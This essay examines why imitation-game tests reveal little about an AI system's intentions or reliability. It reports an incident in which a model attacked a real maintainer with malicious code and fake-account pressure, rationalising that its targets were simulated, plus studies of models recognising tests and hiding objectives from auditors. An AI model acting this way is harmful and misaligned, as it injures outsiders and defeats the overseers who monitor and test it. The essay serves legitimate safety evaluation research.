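
Turing let his interrogator ask almost anything, so one might think that a sufficiently hostile imitation game would uncover whatever a red team could.

The interrogator in an imitation test looks for signs that a respondent is a machine, not for harm. An interrogator who notices unusually neat punctuation can identify the machine and stop without learning whether it gives dangerous advice, which a red-teamer would still have to test.

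A harmful answer may help a machine pass an imitation test, because some interrogators treat errors as a sign of a person. If the machine confidently recommends the wrong dose of a painkiller, an interrogator may reason that a chatbot would have given the right dose, whereas a red-teamer would record the answer as a failure.

An imitation game also puts the machine in an unusual situation. The machine is told to impersonate a person, and it usually has no tools and receives only the interrogator's messages. Its behaviour there is a poor guide to what it will do as a shopping agent with a payment card, especially since the agents in the 2025 competition failed most often when the attack came through outside material.

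An experimenter could turn an imitation test into a search for harmful failures by replacing the human witness with a reference system that never causes the harm in question, and showing the judge only whether each system had caused it. Any difference the judge found would then be a harmful failure. Nobody has such a reference system, so red-teamers compare the tested system's behaviour with written criteria for what counts as a failure.

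## What a pass leaves open about intention

A red-teamer can check a system's actions against written criteria without finding out why it took them. A careless pharmacy assistant and a hostile one might order the same double dose. The reason still matters to the company, because carelessness causes failures more or less at random, while a hostile system could save its failures for when nobody is checking.

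### Three senses of intention

Someone who asks what a system intends may mean a pattern in its behavior, an internal goal, or its stated aim.

An observer can find the pattern by taking what Dennett calls the *intentional stance*: treating the system as if it had beliefs and desires, working out what it would be sensible to do given those, and predicting that the system will do it. Chess players do this when they assume a program wants to win and will therefore take an undefended queen. They don't need to know anything about its code.

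A goal inside a system is an internal state that ranks possible outcomes and steers the system towards those it ranks highly. Changing this state would change the system's choices. The system's stated aim is what it answers when asked what it is trying to do.

Suppose a company's travel assistant books the cheapest flight every time for a year. The accountants can predict every booking by assuming that it wants to save money. But the state that steers its choices ranks flights by departure time, and the earliest flight on the company's routes has always been the cheapest. When an employee asks about its aim, the assistant says that it tries to keep emissions low, because answers like that earned high ratings during training. When the airlines raise their morning fares, the assistant keeps booking the earliest flight and the accountants' predictions fail, but it still says that it cares about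 emissions.

Dennett could fairly reply that the accountants had picked the wrong pattern, since "it wants to leave early" fits the bookings both before and after the change. But they could not have known from a year of bookings which pattern to pick.

### Deceiving on instruction

The experimenter sets the goal in an imitation game, so GPT-4.5's wins show that it can deceive people, but not that it has any desire to.

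The game also penalises honesty. A model that refused to claim to be human would always lose, and its score would look like that of a model unable to pretend convincingly. To find out whether a model tends to deceive, a tester has to remove the instruction to pass as human and give the model a task in which lying would help.

### From the same conduct to the same goals

People often infer a system's goals from its good behaviour under test. If G is a goal such as helping the user, the argument is:

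1. Under this test, the system behaved as a system with goal G would.
2. A system with a different goal would have behaved differently under this test.

Therefore the system has goal G.

The second step applies the linking premise to goals. The premise is false whenever another goal would lead to the same conduct. An assistant that wants to help its users and one that wants high ratings both have reason to answer an easy question correctly. Their answers would differ only where a wrong answer earned a better rating.

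More tests of the same kind don't help reveal an assistant's intention. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an assistant is seeking high ratings. If the assistant is certain to pass each test whether or not it is seeking them, the evaluator should still put the chance at 10 per cent after a thousand passes.

Santos-Grueiro gives a formal version of this problem for systems whose behavior may depend on signs of being tested. Let θ be a hypothesis about the system that determines how it would behave in every situation, perhaps by specifying its goals. The hypothesis gives a policy π_θ(*a* | *h*, *z*), the probability that the system takes action *a* when the interaction so far is *h* and the system has detected the signal *z*. The signal can be anything correlated with testing, such as an unusually tidy set of files. A test *E* can produce only certain interactions,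 which form the set *H_E*.

The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes the system only in the interactions in *H_E*, and there are finitely many of them.
2. The possible hypotheses include some in which the system's conduct depends on *z*.
3. At least two hypotheses, θ and θ′, predict the same conduct throughout *H_E* but different conduct somewhere outside it.

Then *P*_θ(*D*) = *P*_θ′(*D*) for every set of results *D* that the test could produce. This holds because the probability of a transcript depends only on the evaluator's moves, the signal and the system's replies. The evaluator and the signal behave the same way under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption, so does the system. The total variation distance between the two distributions of results is therefore 0.

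If θ₀ is the true hypothesis, the most that any amount of testing under *E* can establish is that it belongs to the set

*I*(*E*, θ₀) = {θ : *P*_θ(*D*) = *P*_θ₀(*D*) for every *D*}.

Santos-Grueiro calls this the indistinguishability set. He illustrates it with an agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another relies on the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third wants to take as few steps as possible, so it takes risky shortcuts unless it sees the guardrails, which it treats as a sign to play safe. All three cross safely in every test, so the results don't show that the second is unreliable or that the third has a different goal.

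The theorem follows almost immediately from its third assumption, which is that there are two hypotheses the test can't separate. It holds even without the signal, because finite testing is enough to leave such pairs. The signal matters because it lets a system behave differently in two situations that differ only in that one looks like a test. Whether training produces such systems is an empirical question, and Santos-Grueiro built a small model to show that ordinary fine-tuning can. He describes the result as conditional and does not claim that behavioural tests are useless.

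### Signs that come from copying

A system's friendly words are also weak evidence of its goals because of how it came to produce them. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) gives the example of a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on. People who say hello usually intend to greet someone, but the toy has no such intention. It says the word because its designer expected children to hear it as a greeting.

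One account describes mimicry in terms of three traits. S1 is a sign that people display, F is the feature it normally indicates, and S2 is the mimic's copy of the sign. For a toy that says "hello", S1 and S2 are the sound "hello" and F is the intention to greet. The best explanation of S2 is that an audience treats S1 as a sign of F. This explanation works whether or not the mimic has F, so S2 is not normally enough to infer that it does.

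Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models are mimics in this sense, because the first stage of their training rewards them only for matching human text. A model's answers would have been different if the texts had been different, even in the same world, but not if the world had been different and the texts the same. By this reasoning, a chatbot's "I'm happy to help" is poor evidence that it wants to help.

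The argument doesn't prove that F is absent. The viceroy butterfly resembles the toxic monarch, but it might happen to be toxic to some predators too. A demanding audience can also force a mimic to acquire the real feature. The obvious way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one, which is why Schwitzgebel and Pober think nothing like Block's lookup machine could evolve.

Their main subject is consciousness. They would presume that aliens who build spaceships are conscious, but would not presume this of a robot built to copy people, even if it behaved equally well. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues instead that consistency requires us to treat a perfect mimic as we treat one another once it meets every observable criterion. But how a sign came about is also evidence. A bank clerk can consistently refuse a perfect-looking banknote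 if she learns that it came from a forger's workshop.

The mimicry argument is weaker for conduct that training has rewarded. Schwitzgebel and Pober acknowledge that later training can reward a model for correct answers and for achieving goals, which makes it less of a pure mimic. If developers have rewarded an agent for finishing difficult tasks, its persistence is not merely copied from human text, and it is better evidence of a goal than anything the agent says about its motives.

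### A moral Turing test

Several philosophers have considered using an imitation game to test whether a machine is moral. *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (Thomas and Hussain, 2023) describes two versions that Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed in 2000. In one, the interrogator may ask only about morality, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't tell its answers from a person's. In the other, the interrogator reads descriptions of morally significant actions, some by a person and some by a machine, and has to identify the machine's.

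Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that such a test is not enough for an ethical evaluation of an autonomous system. According to Thomas and Hussain, one of Arnold and Scheutz's objections is that talking well about morality is different from acting morally. Thomas and Hussain add that someone can correctly say that it is good to help people in need yet never help anyone. They don't think the second version solves this, because the interrogator still judges descriptions and does not see what the machine does in a real situation.

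Arnold and Scheutz propose *verification* instead. Designers would make the system transparent and have it explicitly represent how norms enter its decisions, so that an inspector could check the reasoning as well as the result. For example, a hospital robot might have a rule against entering an occupied room without permission, and the inspector could confirm that the robot checks every plan against that rule. This inspection would give much better evidence of a goal inside the system than an interview would. But verification is hard to apply to a language model, because its developers did not write its norms as separate rules.

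*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends the test as a good sufficient condition for an AI to act morally. This is more plausible if the judge sees a long record of real actions, including ones that required sacrifice. It is least plausible when the test is an interview, because a machine can learn the right answers from text without those answers affecting what it does.

### When words and conduct disagree

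An incident in July 2026 tested this by accident. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute [AISI], 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked an outsider during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluators had given the models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the intended target might install. It submitted the code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, but Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and reasoned that they were simulated. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

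If the model attacked only because it believed that the maintainer was simulated, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation with no internet connection. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was real and that the model was on the real internet, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

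After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 additions, it carried on attacking in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is good evidence that the belief in a simulation was not why the attack continued. It also shows that an interview can mislead, because someone who gave Mythos 5 the conversational version of the moral Turing test at that moment would usually have heard the right answer, even though the model was about to do the opposite. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good conduct may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they don't know enough about the training to check.

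Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The model's reasons were also suspect. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general weakness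 in reasoning does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is difficult to analyse.

Anthropic found similar problems in incidents of its own. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

Invalid reasons of this kind can mislead both human interviewers and programs that monitor the model. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's reasoning made the conduct look acceptable. The best available description of Mythos 5's intention is its pattern of going to great lengths to finish the task. The experiments provide evidence of this pattern in cybersecurity challenges, but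 nobody has yet shown how far it extends to other work.

### Systems that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which the models could attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it did not, the main reason found in its private reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
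|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but they apparently held back for different reasons. If the obstacles disappeared, GPT-5.5 might well attack, while Opus 5.5 would still have the same reason not to. The two models did differ in the earlier stages of the task, where GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack on an outsider and Opus 5.5 never did. The reasons in the table are only indicative, because models often gave several and their written reasoning may not reflect what caused their behaviour.

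Opus 5.5 may also have behaved well because it recognised the test. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. Anthropic's newer models recognised the purpose much more often, both during the task and afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better goals and how much from better recognition of tests.

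Recognising a *simulation* can distort the results in the other direction, because a model that concludes nobody real is at risk may attack more readily than it would in real use. The test would then exaggerate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10 per cent for the other models. GPT-6 Astra was right, which makes its 32 per cent hard to interpret.

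Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of a problem. This seems right, because Mythos 5 also said that its targets were simulated when they were real. A system that attacks whenever it decides a situation is simulated will attack real targets when it decides wrongly.

A model's comments about tests are an imperfect measure of its evaluation awareness. The model might respond to a sign of testing without mentioning the sign, or mention it and behave as it would have anyway. Researchers can check this directly by adding or removing the sign and seeing whether the model's behavior changes.

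Evaluators face the same difficulty when a test finds nothing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as coding assistants and found no confirmed sabotage. Such a result is more reassuring if the models could not tell the test from ordinary work.

### Narrowing the possibilities

Evaluation awareness reverses the roles of the imitation game. The system is now the interrogator and has to tell a test from real use, while the evaluator wants it to fail. If the system can't tell a test from real use, it can't save its bad conduct for real use.

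Santos-Grueiro puts a limit on how different its conduct can be. Let *R* record whether the system is in a test or in real use, with equal odds, and let *Z* be everything it can observe. If its actions depend on *R* only through *Z*, then

*V* ≤ √(2 × *I*(*Z*; *R*)),

where *V* is the total variation distance between its actions in tests and in real use. *I*(*Z*; *R*) is the amount of information that *Z* gives about *R*, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

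Suppose the system can guess correctly 55 per cent of the time, and is equally accurate in tests and in real use. *I*(*Z*; *R*) is then about 0.005, so *V* is at most 0.10. A system that never sabotaged its work in tests could do so on at most 10 per cent of occasions in real use. If it could guess correctly 90 per cent of the time, the limit would be 0.86, which rules out very little. More realistic tests therefore rule out more hypotheses, as long as they include the relevant opportunities to misbehave. For example, if a system would misbehave only when it controls a real bank account, the test has to include a convincing fake one.

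Varied tests help because they give the system more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a hostile system mistakes a test for real use one time in a hundred and then misbehaves. It would pass all 300 of a series of tests only about 5 per cent of the time. An evaluator who initially put the probability that the system was hostile at 10 per cent should lower it to about 0.5 per cent after 300 clean results. This assumes the mistakes are independent. If every test contains the same giveaway and the system always notices it, 300 clean results provide no more evidence than one.

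Evaluators can learn more from a single test in which different goals would lead to different actions. The accountants could have learned more from one booking than from the whole previous year by offering the travel assistant a cheap afternoon flight and an expensive morning one. Järviniemi and colleagues did much the same when they gave Mythos 5 evidence that its target was real.

Evidence from inside a system can distinguish between hypotheses that fit its test behavior equally well. Anthropic's researchers tried this in 2025 with an auditing game, in which one group gave a language model a hidden objective and other groups tried to find it. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on documents about invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They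 then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited other flaws that had appeared only in the documents.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data and analysing the network's internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

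This is encouraging evidence for giving auditors more access, but four teams and one model are too few to show how much the access contributed. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success also doesn't show which mattered more. The data contained documents that practically described the objective. A goal that emerged from millions of small rewards might leave no such documents, and auditors would then have to rely more on the network itself. Santos-Grueiro cautions that it remains an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects a robust commitment rather than a habit that holds only under test.

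## What a pass leaves open about reliability

A system can fail even if it has exactly the goals its developers wanted. An assistant whose goal is for every patient to get the right dose may still occasionally misread a prescription, or make an error on one it handled correctly the day before. A judge usually sees only a few ordinary conversations, each of them once, and so can miss both kinds of error.

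### One failure in 10,000 conversations

Suppose system A never gives dangerous advice. System B behaves exactly like A, except that it gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, at random. The total variation distance between them for a single conversation is 0.0001, so even an ideal judge who sees one conversation is right only ½ + 0.0001/2, or 50.005 per cent, of the time. An experimenter who looked only at the judge's accuracy would need hundreds of millions of games to distinguish that accuracy from guessing.

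Yet if people have a billion conversations with B, about 100,000 of them will contain dangerous advice. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate, and finds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in expected failures.

A judge's accuracy improves only slowly as tests get longer. The chance that 1,000 test conversations with B include at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 per cent. An ideal judge who read all 1,000 would be right 54.8 per cent of the time, and would need about 23,000 conversations to be right 95 per cent of the time. Real tests are usually much smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, mostly Anthropic researchers) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands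 of queries, whereas deployed models handle billions a day.

### How many clean trials are enough

A run of trials without failures does put a limit on the failure rate. Let *p* be the probability of failure in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5 per cent and take logarithms:

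*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than 5 per cent of such runs would be clean.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications among their patients. They recommend it for samples of more than 30. A surgeon with 60 operations and no deaths can conclude only that the risk of death is probably below 5 per cent.

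To show that a system fails in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. The system could still produce up to 100,000 failures in a billion conversations. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the evaluator needs about 47,000 trials to reach the same conclusion.

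The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Thirty thousand conversations about opening hours without an error put no limit on how often a system gives wrong doses. The trials must also be independent. If an evaluator asks a system 300 questions 100 times each, the 30,000 answers are not independent. If the system fails on some questions and never on others, a result with no failures shows only that it probably fails on fewer than 1 per cent of questions of that kind. Attackers choose questions to cause failures, and some systems behave differently when they recognise a test, so the limit can't be relied on in either case.

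The evaluator must also recognise a failure when it happens. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) warns that a reliability estimate is only as good as the reference it uses. It discusses a study in which GPT-4 checked plans for stacking blocks, rejecting only one of 55 valid plans but accepting 38 of 45 invalid ones. If a checker catches only 7 failures in 45, the upper limit on the failure rate is more than six times as high, so 30,000 apparently clean trials would put the true failure rate below about one in 1,600 rather than one in 10,000.

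Finally, the system must stay the same. If the developer updates the model or changes its instructions, the old trials tested a system that customers no longer use. They may still be useful evidence if the change was small, but the rule of three alone doesn't justify applying the old limit to the new system.

### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Evaluators can sometimes learn more from a small test by measuring how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues measure a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. If a query draws out instructions for making a poison once in a thousand attempts, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see a refusal.

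They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to grow predictably with the size of the set. They converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the top score by the same amount.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10^−3. The exponent has halved, and extending the line halves it again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 3 per cent (10^−1.5), and the riskiest of 100,000 about 18 per cent (10^−0.75). These figures are invented, but they show how a test with no visible failures can be used to predict later ones.

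Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding whether to worry, but rather imprecise for a safety guarantee. The forecasts depend on only ten scores, so they are sensitive to which queries are in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source.

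Another approach is to concentrate testing on answers that seem to be going wrong. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a model partway through its answers, use its internal activity to judge which ones are heading towards the failure, and generate more continuations of those. They correct for this oversampling with weights, so if the method makes ten copies of one unfinished answer, each copy counts for a tenth as much.

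Such methods are necessary for very rare failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) says that ordinary sampling can't estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. But the evaluator has to specify the failure in advance, so these methods can't replace a search for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

### Right once and right every time

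Some failures are common enough to find with a few repetitions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

Kelly and colleagues used questions grouped into families of four close variants to compare how often a model was right on a single try with how often it was right consistently, across repeated tries and variants. The five best models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be consistent, with scores ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent.

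The same five models succeeded at least once in every family when given several tries. They could therefore do the tasks, and the stricter score mostly added a measure of how reliably they did them. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A judge who asked each model one question from the exam would have seen very little of this gap.

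A small failure rate also matters more in a long task. If every step has to be right, and each independently succeeds 97 per cent of the time, a 20-step task succeeds 54 per cent of the time (0.97^20).

The exam makes models look worse than they would on ordinary easy questions, because it keeps a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would strike people as absurd. Most people can answer a given question, but that doesn't mean one person would answer all its variants correctly every time. The exam is better evidence of the gap between single and repeated success than of how often a model fails in daily use.

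Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. A typed imitation game can't detect weaknesses in reading images.

Reliability is improving. Google's announcement of the exam, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026), reports significant progress by leading models over six months. Some improvement was to be expected, because the exam's questions were selected because models got them wrong, and some of those errors were due to chance. Better evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which found that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on every benchmark it examined except HealthBench, a test of health conversations.

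### Medical answers

Health is also a subject on which many users can't check what they are told. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, showed 300 people answers to medical questions and tested how they responded (PsyPost covered the study in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice*). Doctors had written some of the answers on an online forum. A language model had written the others, which physicians had sorted into more and less accurate.

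The participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They were also inclined to follow the inaccurate AI answers, which they trusted about as much as the doctors'. For these participants, the linking premise was false for medical accuracy, because they missed an important difference that the physicians had found.

The study leaves open whether doctors could do better than a chatbot. As PsyPost points out, doctors answer on the forum voluntarily and probably aim to be helpful rather than as thorough as possible.

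A newer study, *But it sounded confident*, is somewhat more encouraging. Participants generally recognised accurate advice from a chatbot and often spotted inaccurate advice. They were more likely to miss errors when a condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk. Tentative wording made little difference, since participants rated the chatbot as confident whatever its tone. Disclaimers made them only modestly more willing to seek a second opinion, and the effect varied greatly between scenarios.

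People can also identify a chatbot for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT's answers to real questions about drug treatment with those of physicians. Three evaluators, ranging from beginner to expert, each judged 70 chatbot answers, and together they missed only one. The physicians' answers were better, but the chatbot's were much longer, with a median of 186 words against 77. An evaluator could have identified the chatbot by length alone, without assessing its advice.

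The wider evidence on chatbots' medical answers is fairly favourable. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, reports that evaluators often judged AI answers more complete or helpful than physicians' answers. Studies that checked for accuracy found occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors, though in one study physicians rated a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful. Such findings are weak evidence about rare harm. If a study checks 70 answers and finds none that would cause serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent by the rule of three.

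### The same error rate on different cases

Suppose a pharmacist and a machine each make an error in 1 per cent of orders. The pharmacist's errors mostly come late in long shifts, so the pharmacy has a colleague recheck every order after the eighth hour, which catches 80 per cent of the pharmacist's errors. The machine's errors are spread evenly over the day. If a quarter of the orders come after the eighth hour, the recheck catches only 25 per cent of the machine's errors, even if the colleague notices every error in the orders rechecked. After the recheck, 0.2 per cent of the pharmacist's orders and 0.75 per cent of the machine's still reach customers with an error.

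Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that many safeguards are designed for the kinds of mistakes people make. Casinos rotate their dealers because people slip up when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff mark the limb to be operated on so that the surgeon doesn't choose the wrong one. People who make mistakes in calculus also tend to make several, and to admit that they don't know the subject. By contrast, they say, language models make errors at seemingly random times and across subjects, and are as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

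*Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing* (2026) describes a similar problem in library records. A cataloguer who misunderstands a rule often makes the same mistake throughout a batch, so a colleague who notices it can correct all the affected records. A language model's errors may differ from one record to the next, which makes them harder to find and correct.

But the contrast isn't always so sharp. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, found that people who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again. The models were consistent too, and even failures that looked like quirks of one model turned up in others. So "random" is probably too strong a description of AI errors in general, since some are systematic but occur where people don't expect them.

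*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 1,700 people with two language models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort, on puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

To study the wrong answers, they started from a short program for the correct rule and had a language model edit it until it produced the same wrong grid. This worked for roughly half of people's errors and slightly more of the models'. The resulting programs showed similar mistakes in both groups, such as rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the odd shape red, but many people apparently coloured the one on the right, which happened to work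 in the first two examples.

The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors on the same puzzle, using features of these programs. For the two model set-ups that were more accurate than people, the classifiers were not reliably better than chance. Yet people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Across puzzles, the correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model set-ups. A judge who looked at wrong answers one at a time might conclude that people and these models fail in the same way. Someone relying on the models would also need to know which puzzles they fail on, which a judge can't learn from a single answer.

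If a pharmacist and a machine struggle with different prescriptions, each may catch errors that the other would miss when they check each other's work. The puzzle results suggest that a person might be a better check on a model than a second model, but the results cover only two models, and three of the four set-ups used the same one.

Schneier and Sanders propose two responses: train models to make more human mistakes, or build safeguards for the mistakes models already make. The first could help if the human mistakes replaced stranger ones that existing safeguards miss. If training only added human mistakes to the others, the system would be less reliable, although it might do better in an imitation game. As a safeguard, they suggest asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different words and combining the answers. This helps with scattered errors, but not if the model makes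 the same error every time.

### When matching a person is a sensible standard

People are unreliable too, and it would be unreasonable to reject a machine for an error rate we accept in the person it replaces. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence that examiners are inconsistent. In 1912 and 1913, Starch and Elliott found that teachers gave identical exams marks dozens of points apart. In a clinical examination for British doctors, differences in strictness between examiners changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In a study of computing education, 28 graders using the same marking scheme barely agreed with each other, and were inconsistent when they marked the same work again.

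The paper concludes that any examiner, human or AI, needs validation. So does anyone who decides whether a trial counts as a failure. If human judgments are the reference, some of a machine's apparent errors may be human errors.

Matching a person is a sensible standard when a person would otherwise do the work and does it well enough. It is less sensible when much better performance is available. For example, a pocket calculator that made as many errors as a clerk would be unacceptable. The standard can also be too lenient if the person's errors are tolerable only because someone else catches them, as in the pharmacy with the late-shift check.

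To compare the reliability of its pharmacists and a machine, a pharmacy chain has to measure outcomes, not whether customers can tell who answered them. It should count the wrong doses that reach customers, give more weight to the dangerous ones, and include the checks it will actually use with each system. It should also give the pharmacists and the machine the same mix of prescriptions, since a machine that handles only the easy ones will look safer than it is.

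Such a comparison needs a lot of data if failures are rare. Suppose pharmacists make a dangerous error in two orders out of 10,000 and the machine makes one in 10,000. The chain would need about 235,000 orders from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with the usual test. It could collect this data while pharmacists still check every order from the machine before it goes out and record each error they catch.
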